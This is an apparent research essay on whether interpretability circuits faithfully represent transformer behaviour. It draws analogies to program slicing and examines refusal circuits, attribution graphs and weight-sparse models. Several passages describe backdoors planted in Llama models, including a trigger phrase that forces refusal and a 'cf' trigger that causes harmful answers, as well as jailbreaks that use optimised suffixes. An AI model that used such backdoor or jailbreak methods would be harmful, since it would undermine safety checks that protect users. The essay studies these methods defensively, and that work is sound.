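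If a set of components is sufficient for a behaviour, those components can produce it. This is a good reason to study them or train them further, but it leaves open when the full model behaves that way. The word "faithfulness" can obscure this gap. In *SafeSeek*, a method for finding safety circuits, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) say they test a circuit's faithfulness by keeping only the circuit and measuring, for example, how often attacks on it succeed. That measurement describes only the circuit, and it is evidence of agreement with the model only when compared with the model's responses to the same prompts.

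Evidence that a circuit is necessary for a behaviour can instead be used to remove that behaviour. Yu and colleagues planted a backdoor in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that it refused any request beginning with a certain nonsense phrase. Removing 0.42% of the neurons cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0% on the kind of prompts used to plant it, and to 0.4% on another kind. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%. No circuit has to stand in for a model here, because people would use the edited model itself and can test it directly.

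A behaviour can also disappear because the model breaks, so it is necessary to check the model's other abilities. In one variant of the search, Yu and colleagues left out the technique that makes every mask value exactly 0 or 1 during training. The backdoor's success rate again fell to 0%, but so did accuracy on GSM8K. They concluded that the model had collapsed and that the low success rate was not evidence about the backdoor.

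A verdict on the full model requires agreement, although only the half of it that rules out false reassurance. Mueller and colleagues offer two scores that help to separate agreement from sufficiency. Both use the normalised faithfulness score f, which is 1 when the circuit prefers the correct answer as strongly as the full model does. They measure f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If k is the share of edges in the circuit, the two scores are approximately

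$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) increases when a circuit performs the task more strongly. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) increases when the circuit departs from the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used both scores, explains that a CMD of 0 means the circuit and model do not differ in how they predict the correct answer.

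Suppose the task is refusal and a circuit has f = 1.5. It refuses more strongly than the model, so it has a better CPR and a worse CMD than a circuit with f = 1. A safety argument should use CMD here, but CMD ignores the direction of the error. This circuit tends to give false reassurance about the model. A circuit with f = 0.5 is just as far from 1, but it refuses less strongly than the model, so it tends to raise false alarms.

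### Agreement under interventions

Two systems can give the same answers in different ways. One calculator might add two-digit numbers by carrying the one, while another looks up every sum in a table. Both give 42 for 17 + 25. We can tell them apart by interfering with the calculation. If we set the carry to 0 halfway through, the first gives 32, while the second has no carry to set.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) builds a general theory on this idea. It treats both the network and a proposed explanation of it as causal models, which are sets of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. An intervention replaces some of these rules, in the simplest case by fixing variables at chosen values. The explanation is a causal abstraction of the network if its variables correspond to parts of the network and matching interventions on the two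 always have matching results. Geiger and colleagues want to exclude "just-so" stories, which may sound plausible but have nothing to do with how the network works inside. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) notes in a survey of this work that the match can be exact or approximate. For large language models, the practical aim is an approximate match, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

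The usual test is the interchange intervention, which Mueller and colleagues illustrate with addition. Researchers give a language model 17 + 25, but replace the activations that supposedly store the carry with the same activations from a run on 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If those activations store the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the explanation give the same output.

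We can run this test on the two-unit network by taking the value of u from one input and everything else from another. The full model refuses when u from the first input is greater than 2v from the second, and the circuit refuses when u is greater than 0. Four inputs give 16 ordered pairs, and the model and circuit agree on 14, an accuracy of 87.5%. They disagree only when v comes from the harmful request with the trigger and u comes from either harmful request. If no test input includes the trigger, accuracy is 100%. Interventions on the circuit's own parts therefore don't reveal a missing part that is inactive on all the test prompts.

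The choice of test prompts can cause a more serious problem. Mueller and colleagues discard every example the model gets wrong before running interchange tests. This makes sense for explaining how a model gets sums right, and they mention explaining a model's failures as a possible extension. In a study of refusal, where the right response to a harmful request is to refuse, the same filter would remove every prompt in $B_M$, so the results could never show false reassurance, however bad the circuit was.

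Causal abstraction supports predictions about a changed model, such as what happens if someone suppresses one component of the circuit. A verdict on the unchanged model requires less, because it depends only on how the model behaves without interference. Reps and Yang's theorem about slices is between these two in strength, since it covers every statement in the slice but not runs in which someone overwrites a variable midway.

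### Refusal circuits that refuse more than their models

Base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to refuse harmful requests, still refuse some of them. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuits behind these refusals in Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They used an instruction-trained version of Mistral because the base version did not reliably follow the prompt format, so only the other two are base models.

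Their search gives each neuron in the MLP layers an adjustable value that switches it on or off, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It uses harmful prompts that come with two ready-made responses, a refusal and a harmful answer. For each prompt x the search runs the model twice, once with only the circuit's neurons switched on and once with only the complement's. It then adjusts the switches to reduce

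$$-\log C(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)\;-\;\log \bar C(y_{\text{harmful}}\mid x)\;+\;0.05\,s,$$

where $\bar C$ is the model with the circuit's neurons set to zero and s measures the size of the circuit. The first term falls as the circuit gives the refusal a higher probability, and the second falls as the complement gives the harmful answer a higher probability. The search used 100 prompts and stopped after 50 updates.

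This formula does not depend on how the full model responds to x. The search pushes the circuit to refuse a harmful request even if the full model would answer it. When the search succeeds on such a request, the circuit's refusal gives false reassurance about the full model.

The search also covers only MLP neurons. Every attention head stays active in both the circuit and the complement, much as every MLP layer did in the IOI experiments. The circuits contain less than 1% of the MLP neurons, but they produce refusals with the model's entire attention mechanism active.

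Yu and colleagues then tested the circuits on harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset they had not used in the search. The last column follows from the others.

| Model | Full model refuses | Circuit refuses | Complement refuses | False reassurance from the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.04% | 100% | 0% | 51.96% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.15% | 100% | 0% | 64.85% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.63% | 100% | 0% | 84.37% |

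We usually can't tell from overall refusal rates how often two systems disagree, but here we can because the Llama circuit refuses every prompt. It therefore disagrees with Llama-3-8B on the 51.96% of prompts that the model does not refuse. If we count any failure to refuse as harm, each of these disagreements is a false reassurance. Someone who judged the model by this circuit would wrongly conclude that it refuses every harmful request in the test.

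The exact figures are a little uncertain. According to an appendix, the test used 50 prompts, which could only give multiples of 2%, and Mistral refused 8 of them, or 16%. The size of the gap also depends on the harm predicate, because a response that isn't a refusal need not be harmful. On HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts, the full Mistral model refused 35.85% of the time, and an automatic judge rated 42.14% of its responses harmful, so at least 22% were neither. If harm means dangerous content rather than just a missing refusal, the circuits probably give false reassurance less often than the table suggests.

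It is also unclear whether the circuits respond to harmfulness at all. Yu and colleagues report how often the full models refuse harmless prompts, before and after safety training, but not how often the isolated circuits do. The search used only harmful prompts, so it never penalised a circuit for refusing a harmless request, and a circuit that refused everything would also score 100%.

The evidence that the circuit is necessary is better. On HarmBench, setting the circuit's neurons to zero reduced Llama's refusal rate from 55.35% to 0% and raised its harmful response rate from 48.43% to 91.19%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left the harmful response rate almost unchanged, at 49.06%. The result for Qwen is less clear. Removing its circuit raised the harmful response rate from 32.70% to 88.68%, but removing random neurons raised it to 64.15%, more than half of that increase.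 Yu and colleagues used only one random selection for each model, so it is hard to say how typical the results for random neurons are.

Yu and colleagues built the circuits to find out where to train, and none of this counts against that use. Their method, Safety Circuit Alignment, restricts safety training to the neurons in the circuit, in the hope of disturbing the model's other abilities less. When they trained Llama-3-8B on pairs of safe and harmful responses, its rate of harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 50.31% to 0.63%, compared with 16.98% after the same training without the restriction. When they trained it on example refusals instead, it refused 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 18.8% without the restriction. Over four training runs on Llama, the harmful rate averaged 5.48% when they trained the circuit's neurons and 20.28% when they trained an equal number of random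 ones.

The restriction does not always help. After training on example refusals, Qwen responded harmfully to 6.92% of HarmBench prompts with the restriction and 0.63% without it, though it also refused 28.4% of harmless prompts without the restriction, compared with 6.8% with it. Yu and colleagues found that the method improved safety and reduced needless refusals on average. These results come from the complete trained models, so they don't depend on whether the circuit agrees with the model or is the only one. Repeated searches on the same model found refusal circuits that overlapped very little.

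The SafeSeek study tested refusal circuits in models that had already had safety training. Yu and colleagues' general formula minimises the KL divergence between circuit and model, which would favour agreement, but for refusal they require only that the circuit refuse harmful prompts and the rest of the model not refuse them. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time on the full Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.0% of the time on its circuit. This gap is much smaller than those in base models, but only because the full model is seldom harmful. The circuit still reproduced none of the model's harmful responses. A success rate of zero also doesn't show that the circuit refuses sensibly, because meaningless text would count as harmless too.

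For Qwen3-8B, the rates of harmful behaviour on AgentHarm were 6.3% for the model and 7.8% for the circuit. From the formula above, we know only that false alarms exceed false reassurances by 1.5 percentage points, so even with rates this close, the rate of false reassurance could be anything from 0 to 6.3%. To calculate it, we would need to know how often the circuit and the model were both harmful on the same prompt.

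### Circuits for the harmful behaviour itself

The refusal circuits err towards safety because the search selects them for refusing. A search for the parts that produce harm is likely to err towards harm. In another SafeSeek experiment, Yu and colleagues planted a backdoor that made Llama give harmful responses when a prompt contained the letters "cf". The full model did so on 90.6% of such prompts, and the isolated circuit did so on 100%. On prompts without the trigger, the search pushes the circuit away from the model's normal answers, because it is designed to separate the backdoor from everything else.

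*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) studies circuits for harmful responses in Llama-2-7B-chat, a model without a planted backdoor. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. Each jailbreak in the paper is a harmful request followed by a string of odd characters that an algorithm has optimised to make the model begin its answer with words like "Sure, here is". The researchers used 100 of these prompts to search for circuits and tested the circuits on 50 more.

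They used two search methods and judged the results of each with a different measure. For edge attribution patching, they measured how much probability the circuit gave to the desired answer, "Sure", which doesn't show how closely the circuit agrees with the full model. For subnetwork probing, which tunes a mask over all the edges together, they measured that agreement, using the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's on the answer tokens.

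Suppose a jailbreak fails because the full model gives "Sure" a probability of 40% and the first word of a refusal 60%. A circuit that copies these probabilities exactly has a loss of $-\ln 0.4$, about 0.92, against the desired answer, "Sure". A circuit that gives "Sure" 99% has a loss of only 0.01, although it complies where the model refuses. KL divergence from the full model favours the exact copy, which scores 0, over the circuit that complies, which scores about 2.1. So a low loss against the desired answer shows that the circuit can produce the start of a jailbroken response, but not that it does so when the model does.

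In these experiments, edge attribution patching did not reach a low loss using circuits with fewer than 10% of the model's edges, while subnetwork probing did well at that size on its own measure. Because the measures differ, the results don't directly show which method's circuits match the model better.

Mehrbod and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was necessary. They removed a circuit with 5% of the edges while the model chose its first word, then let the full model continue. When they removed circuits found with three answer tokens, the model refused 80% of the jailbreak prompts in a general set and 48% in a set about hacking and theft. Starting the response with a random token instead led to refusal rates of 30% and 28% on the two sets, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the first word. When they removed the circuit for the whole response, the model produced nonsense.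 They note that they did not check whether the circuit preserves the model's performance on tasks other than jailbreaking.

Subnetwork probing reached a low KL divergence on jailbreak prompts, but this doesn't show whether the circuit agrees with the model on other prompts. If those jailbreaks succeed, a circuit that begins every response with "Sure" would match the model's first word on all of them. To tell such a circuit from one that tracks the model, we would need to test it on prompts that the model refuses, including jailbreaks that fail.

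## Data and control dependence inside a transformer

A slicer may remove a statement only if no chain of dependences leads from it to the criterion. We can apply the same rule to a network by treating each edge of its graph as a data dependence and the logit of one token as the criterion. The rule removes almost nothing, because nearly every neuron affects each output, as Zhang, Li and colleagues point out in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A transformer has a few exceptions, such as the last MLP layer's outputs at earlier positions, which cannot affect the prediction at the end of the text because no later attention layer can carry them there. But the model uses the same weights at the final position, so a static slice would still contain every weight.

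Circuits are smaller than slices because circuit methods also drop influences that are present but small, whereas classical slicing keeps any statement that might affect the result. Small effects can add up. If 5,000 discarded edges each add 0.001 to the logit difference between refusing and complying, together they add 5, which multiplies the odds of refusal by about 148.

### Gates as tests

The counterpart of control dependence is less obvious. A standard transformer runs every component on every input, always in the same order and without branches, so by Ferrante and colleagues' definition no step in a single forward pass (one run from the text to the logits) is control dependent on any other.

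That doesn't mean the network makes no decisions. Compiler designers have long known how to express a decision without a branch. *Conversion of control dependence to data dependence* (1983) describes a method that stores the result of each test in a logical variable and makes the controlled statements use it. In arithmetic form, the permission program's test on `mode` becomes

```
g = (mode == 7)
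allow = g * 1 + (1 - g) * 0
```

where `g` is 1 if the test succeeds and 0 otherwise. Now `allow` has a data dependence on `g`, and `g` has one on `mode`, so a slicer that follows only data dependence finds the test. The 1983 paper is about compilers, and the extension to networks is not its own, but many parts of a transformer have this form, with one computed number scaling another. The test is then already in the graph, and a researcher loses it only by treating `g` as a constant.

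The ReLU function is the simplest gate. Huybrechs (2025), in *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*, writes it as an if-statement that returns x when x is at least 0 and otherwise returns 0. Huybrechs shows how to build more general if-statements out of ReLUs, with the restriction that the two branches must give the same value at the threshold, because a ReLU network's output can't jump. For whole-number modes, three ReLUs are enough to compute `allow`:

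$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{mode}-6)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{mode}-7)+\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{mode}-8).$$

This is 1 when the mode is 7 and 0 for every other whole number. But at 6.5 it is 0.5, which would half-grant a permission, something the original program could never do. A ReLU therefore resembles control dependence, but it varies continuously. Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU, whose units still output small values when they are nominally off.

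Software testers have made similar comparisons. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs as the counterpart of a program's execution path. Once this pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function. But n ReLUs have up to $2^n$ patterns, and the paper calls testing all of them intractable. *TensorFuzz* (2018) explains that testers can't simply measure branch coverage, the share of a program's branches that their tests have used, and describes a substitute called neuron coverage, which is full if every hidden unit is positive on at least one test. In the two-unit refusal network, testing only harmful requests without the trigger would not achieve full coverage, because v is 0 on all of them. That would at least warn the researcher that the tests had never activated v. But neuron coverage checks units one at a time, so it can miss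 behaviour that needs an unusual combination of units.

Attention is also a kind of gate. At position i, a head computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every position j it can read from, using the query at i and the key at j. It then turns the scores into weights and adds up the values:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j.$$

An attention head's closest equivalent in an ordinary program is reading from an array at a computed index, as in `y = memory[k]`. The result depends on both the contents of the cell and whatever set `k`. An attention head gives every position a weight above zero instead of picking a single cell, so this too is a continuous form of control dependence. Because the weights add up to 1, raising the score of one position takes weight away from all the others.

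Normalisation resembles control least. Before a component reads the residual stream, the model rescales the stream by a measure of its overall size. This step doesn't choose between alternatives, but the scale has a data dependence on everything that earlier components have written, so each of them slightly changes how strongly all the others count. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed this step from every GPT-2 model with only a small rise in loss. For the largest, GPT-2 XL, the loss on ordinary text rose by 0.03. The resulting models don't have this dependence, so a researcher studying them doesn't need to assume it away.

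### Expert routing and the generation loop

Some models contain real branches. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) describes this as the dominant design for frontier language models. The router multiplies the current vector by a matrix to get one score per expert, and only the experts with the highest scores run. Whether an expert runs depends on this comparison, which is control dependence in the full sense. The selection is also discontinuous, because a tiny change in the vector can swap one expert for another with a nearly equal score.

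The same paper follows 500 occurrences of the colon through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The colon takes different routes depending on whether it marks a type in Python code, introduces a phrase or separates hours from minutes. A circuit that included the experts on one of these routes, but not the components that affect the router's choices, would have the same gap as the permission slice without line 4. *RouterInterp* (2026) tries to fill that gap by finding the features that best predict when an expert runs and having a language model describe them. Even if those features predict well, something else could also affect the router.

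A model could also use routes other than the one it takes. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the selected routes with others that use the same amount of compute in the same frozen models. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, they consistently found routes that gave the right token a higher probability but that the router did not select. They attribute this to training, which scores only the route that runs. Similarly, watching ordinary runs of a program reveals nothing about what the code in an untaken branch would do.

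Every language model that writes more than one token also has a loop around the forward pass:

```
repeat
    token = sample(model(text))
    text = text + token
until token == end_marker
```

Each further pass is control dependent on the test in the last line. The test is also control dependent on itself, because its result determines whether it runs again. Ferrante and colleagues deliberately worded their definition to allow this. The sampled token also becomes part of the next pass's input, which is a data dependence that goes through an all-or-nothing choice. If "Sure" and "Sorry" are almost equally likely as the first word of a response, a small change in the logits can determine which one the model samples, and the rest of the response may depend on that word. If the model can operate other software, the sampled text determines which program runs next, which is another control dependence.

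A circuit for one token covers a single round of this loop, while the harm predicate usually applies to the whole response. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) partly addresses this by building a separate circuit graph for each of several selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and combining them into sentence-level graphs. But each token's graph takes the earlier text as given, including the words the model sampled itself, so it can't explain why the model was continuing that text and not another.

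### What attribution graphs hold fixed

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduces the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a model reaches one token on one prompt. Its nodes are mostly features, units that are inactive on most inputs and often correspond to a concept a person can name. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the model's MLP layers.

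When Ameisen and colleagues substituted the imitation for the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts, from a set that excluded easy predictions. So for each prompt they studied, they added the remaining errors back in as constants and fixed the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

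Holding these values fixed makes the graph easy to calculate. The input to a feature t, before its own threshold, is now a plain sum over earlier nodes,

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of node s and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to t. Each term in the sum is an edge. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it too, typically removing nine tenths of the nodes and losing 20% of the behaviour it explains.

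However, the graph can't show what set the fixed values. In the permission program, if the mode is 7 and we fix `g` at 1, the calculation reduces to `allow = 1`, which no longer contains `mode`. This is the same incorrect slice that followed data dependence and left out the test on line 4.

A graph that holds attention weights fixed can miss a feature's effect on the output. Suppose an attention head reads two positions with values 1 and 0 and attention scores 2 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is about 0.88. If a single earlier feature is responsible for the whole score of 2, removing that feature makes both scores 0, and the output falls to 0.5. The graph has no edge for this effect, so it predicts that the output stays at 0.88.

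Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and give examples where it makes their graphs "essentially useless". In one, a text about visiting Aunt Sally ends with the word "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model came to attend to that word. In another, the model is given three possible years for the end of the Second World War and correctly picks option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but omits the step that identifies 1945 as correct.

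Two further gaps matter for safety. The first is that the graph normally shows only active features, although a feature's inactivity can be decisive. Ameisen and colleagues found features for being unable to answer, which other features switch off when the question concerns a familiar name. Explaining why the model then makes something up requires explaining why those features were inactive. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, and someone who doesn't already suspect such a mechanism may not think of the right comparison. The second gap comes from the error constants, which have no incoming edges. When the model refused a scrambled request for password-stealing software, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

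The repaired model also diverges from the original as soon as someone intervenes on it. One layer after an intervention, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The effects differed more in later layers, especially in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalisation causes this.

Later the same year, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, accounted for much of the missing attention computation. An attention head's score is the dot product of two vectors, one from each position. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, and one can list the pairs that contribute most. For "Aunt Sally", the important heads respond to features on "Sally" that mark it as the name of an aunt or uncle.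 When Kamath and colleagues removed those features from these heads' keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunts' names instead. In the multiple-choice example, heads attend to the option with a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option changed the model's answer.

This explains the scores but not the attention pattern, because a position's weight also depends on the other positions' scores. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores by hand but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. To separate the heads, they also had to switch to a different kind of feature, which makes the effects through MLP layers nonlinear. Errors still kept them from seeing how the model determines that 1945 is correct.

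Another approach is to change the model so that attention is easier to follow. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains GPT-2 so that most attention connections have exactly zero effect. On average, explaining 90% of the effect along an edge of the graph then takes 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in the ordinary model.

Holding attention fixed is still common. *ADAG* (2026), which automatically produces and describes attribution graphs, treats the gates in attention and MLPs as constant multipliers. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to image-generating models, fixes attention and normalisation. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML) still describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

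### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

One could avoid dense connections by training a network with few of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most weights to be exactly 0. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Many dependences are absent from these models, so their dependence graphs are much closer to that of an ordinary program.

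The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of nodes, that could perform it while every other node was fixed at its average over the training text. A node can be as small as one neuron or one channel of an attention head. The search adjusts on/off switches for all the nodes together and stops at a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% on the correct token. At the same loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a comparable dense model. Removing a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, which showed that the circuits were also necessary.

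The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another records which kind it is. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second's output to the end of the string. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. Pruning removed the other 32 because the task didn't need them, so even here, following every dependence would have produced a larger circuit.

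Gao and colleagues' best evidence that a circuit matched its model came from a task of closing nested lists. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. If the full model does the same, a very long list should dilute the signal. When the researchers gave the full model such lists, it closed nested lists as if they were flat. Unmatched brackets in a code comment caused the opposite mistake. These tests are more convincing than a low loss because they concern the full model and use inputs that the search had not used. But the researchers examined only three circuits in this much depth, and chose those tasks because they looked simple. They also say that replacing activations with their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense ones of similar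 ability.

### Small circuits that do something else

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held. On two of three language tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and on the third, two did. The circuits also looked easy to interpret. Drori then tested whether they did what the full models do.

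Drori first tested pruning on a nonsensical task. In the ordinary version, the model completes "when rita went to the woods," with "she" and the same sentence about Leo with "he". Drori changed the correct next word to "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Training on stories gives a model no reason to produce either word there, yet pruning found a circuit of only about 30 nodes that gave these answers with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes, so the circuit for the nonsensical task was only slightly harder to find.

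The pruning method, like the search for refusal circuits in base models, rewards a circuit for giving the desired answer, regardless of what the full model would output. Unlike program slicing, pruning can therefore assemble a behaviour from parts that the model never uses that way, if it has enough nodes to choose from.

Attention is the part of the transformer that most resembles control. One circuit for the ordinary pronoun task uses a single attention head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last word to the name, but in the circuit it attends equally to every word because pruning has removed all of its query and key nodes. The circuit still gets the answer right because its remaining value nodes are strongly active on names and almost inactive on other words, so a plain average over the sentence picks up the name. The circuit lacks the step that selects the name,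 much as the faulty permission slice lacked line 4, but its answers on these prompts don't reveal this. A sentence with two names probably would reveal it, since equal attention mixes them.

Some of the nodes that survived pruning had changed their roles, which Reps and Yang's theorem rules out for the statements in a slice. Drori gives three examples:

- One responds to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit.
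- Another indicates the gender of the first name at the end of the sentence in the circuit, while in the full model its activation there doesn't depend on that name.
- A third separates questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

Someone who labelled these nodes by watching the circuit run would be wrong about the model, because pruning changes the inputs to the nodes it keeps. This can happen in any circuit when the rest of the model is ablated.

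Normalisation gave the circuits another way to succeed. Suppose that 50 components of the full model each add 0.1 in the direction of the correct answer, for a total of 5, and that the stream has a size of 10. After normalisation, the signal is 0.5. A circuit that keeps three of those components adds only 0.3, but if pruning also shrinks the stream to a size of 0.6, the three components produce the same normalised signal as the original 50. Drori confirmed that the stream was smaller in the pruned models. Fixing the normalisation scale at the full model's value would reduce the circuit's signal in this example to 0.03. When Drori fixed the scales in this way, much larger circuits were needed to reach a given loss.

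So fixing the scales hides a dependence in an attribution graph, but here it prevents a kind of cheating. It is only a partial solution, because the fixed scale comes from a run of the full model, where the complement helped determine it. To compute the scale on its own, the circuit would have to contain everything that writes to the stream.

Finally, Drori tested how the circuits behave on slightly different prompts. The task was a simplified version of IOI, with sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In every prompt used for pruning, the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. These rules disagree when both people have the same gender. If Leo goes to the shop and Alex, also male, urges someone, the first rule gives "him" and the second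 gives "her".

The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on prompts with different genders and 0.81 on prompts with the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near 0 on the same-gender prompts. They had learned the wrong rule, but their performance on the original prompts did not distinguish them from the circuits that had learned the right one.

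Fixing the normalisation scales improved these results for the larger of two models but made them worse for the smaller one, which surprised Drori. The 100 runs for each model shared settings that Drori had tuned in advance, so they may not be fully independent, and an unlucky choice of settings could explain the difference.

Drori limits the conclusion to the pruning method and doesn't claim that weight-sparse training is a mistake. Gao and colleagues replaced removed nodes with their averages, whereas Drori used zeros because they usually gave smaller circuits. With averages, even the pronoun task needed around 100 nodes. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful. We therefore can't assume that Gao and colleagues' circuits have the same faults, and their successful predictions about long lists are evidence that at least one of those circuits doesn't.

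Other work on sparse models avoids pruning for a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines weights one at a time, partly in models from Drori's work, and finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than these pruned circuits, because the pruning used for attribution graphs doesn't directly reward the right answer. But Drori says someone should check whether the graphs make wrong predictions about new prompts.

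## Static and dynamic slices: which inputs a circuit speaks for

The circuits that failed on same-gender prompts did well on the prompts Drori used to find them. A program slice can also fail on some inputs and still be correct, because its definition can limit the inputs it has to cover. Weiser's static slices must be correct for every input on which the program halts, while Korel and Laski's dynamic slices must be correct only for one given input.

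### Slices for some of the inputs

In the permission program, line 2 sets `allow` to 0, line 5 changes it to 1 if the mode is 7, and line 7 prints it. When the mode is 0, a dynamic slice for `allow` needs only two lines.

```
2  allow = 0
7  print(allow)
```

The slice is correct because it prints 0 in mode 0, as the program does. But it omits the line that reads the mode and the branch that sets `allow` to 1. In mode 7, the program grants permission, while the slice still prints 0. If granting permission is the harm to rule out, the slice gives false reassurance even though the slicer worked correctly.

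Programmers often start from a single run that went wrong, so they use dynamic slices. Beszédes, Faragó and colleagues (2002), in *Union Slices for Program Maintenance*, observe that static slices are often too large to help someone maintaining a program. Dynamic slices are more precise, but each applies to only one test case.

A conditioned slice is a compromise between a static and a dynamic slice, and must be correct for every input that meets a stated condition. Mastroeni and Zanardini, who credit conditioned slicing to a 1998 paper by Canfora and colleagues, describe all three kinds of slice with a single criterion, $(I, X, n)$, where X is a set of variables, n is a point in the program, and I is the set of inputs on which the slice and the program must agree. The set I contains every input for a static slice, one input for a dynamic slice, and the inputs that satisfy the condition for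 a conditioned slice.

The two-line slice above is also a conditioned slice for the condition that the mode is not 7. This is a much stronger claim about the same two lines. Running both programs once is enough to establish the claim for one input in mode 0, but establishing it for every mode except 7 requires reasoning about the test on line 4, because no number of runs can cover infinitely many modes.

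A safety property is like a conditioned slicing criterion because it covers every prompt in a stated set D. A few recent circuits have guarantees over a continuous region of inputs, but most have only a list of prompts and a score.

### NNSlicer and its successors

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues applied dynamic slicing to neural networks with their tool NNSlicer. The slicing criterion is a set of inputs and a set of output neurons. The slice is the set of neurons and connections that contribute significantly to those outputs on those inputs.

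NNSlicer works in three phases. In the profiling phase it runs the network on all the training data and records the average activation of each neuron. In the forward phase it runs the inputs of interest and subtracts these averages, so a neuron that always sits near 5 gets a value near 0. In the backward phase it starts at the chosen outputs and works back through the layers, deciding how much each connection contributed. For a neuron n that adds up weighted inputs, the contribution of its i-th connection is

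$$c_i = C_n \times \Delta y_n \times w_i\,\Delta x_i.$$

$C_n$ is the contribution that NNSlicer has already assigned to neuron n, and $\Delta y_n$ is n's activation minus its average. $w_i$ is the connection's weight, and $\Delta x_i$ is the same difference for the neuron it comes from. If $C_n$ is 1, $\Delta y_n$ is 2, $w_i$ is 0.5 and $\Delta x_i$ is −1, then $c_i$ is −1. It is negative because the connection lowered n's activation, while the activation overall was above its average.

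NNSlicer keeps only the sign of each contribution, adding 1 to a running total or subtracting 1 from it. It skips the smallest contributions as long as their combined effect on n stays below a threshold. For several inputs, it adds up the totals and keeps whatever doesn't come to 0. It therefore drops a connection that scores +1 on one input and −1 on another, even though the connection mattered on both.

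Zhang and colleagues tried the tool on image classifiers, first to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the network. They trained a decision tree on 10,000 normal images to predict an image's label from its slice, then flagged any image on which the tree and the network disagreed. Across 17 kinds of attack, this method caught every adversarial image, and on average 83% of the images it flagged were adversarial. The best earlier method also caught every adversarial image, but only 67% of the images it flagged were adversarial.

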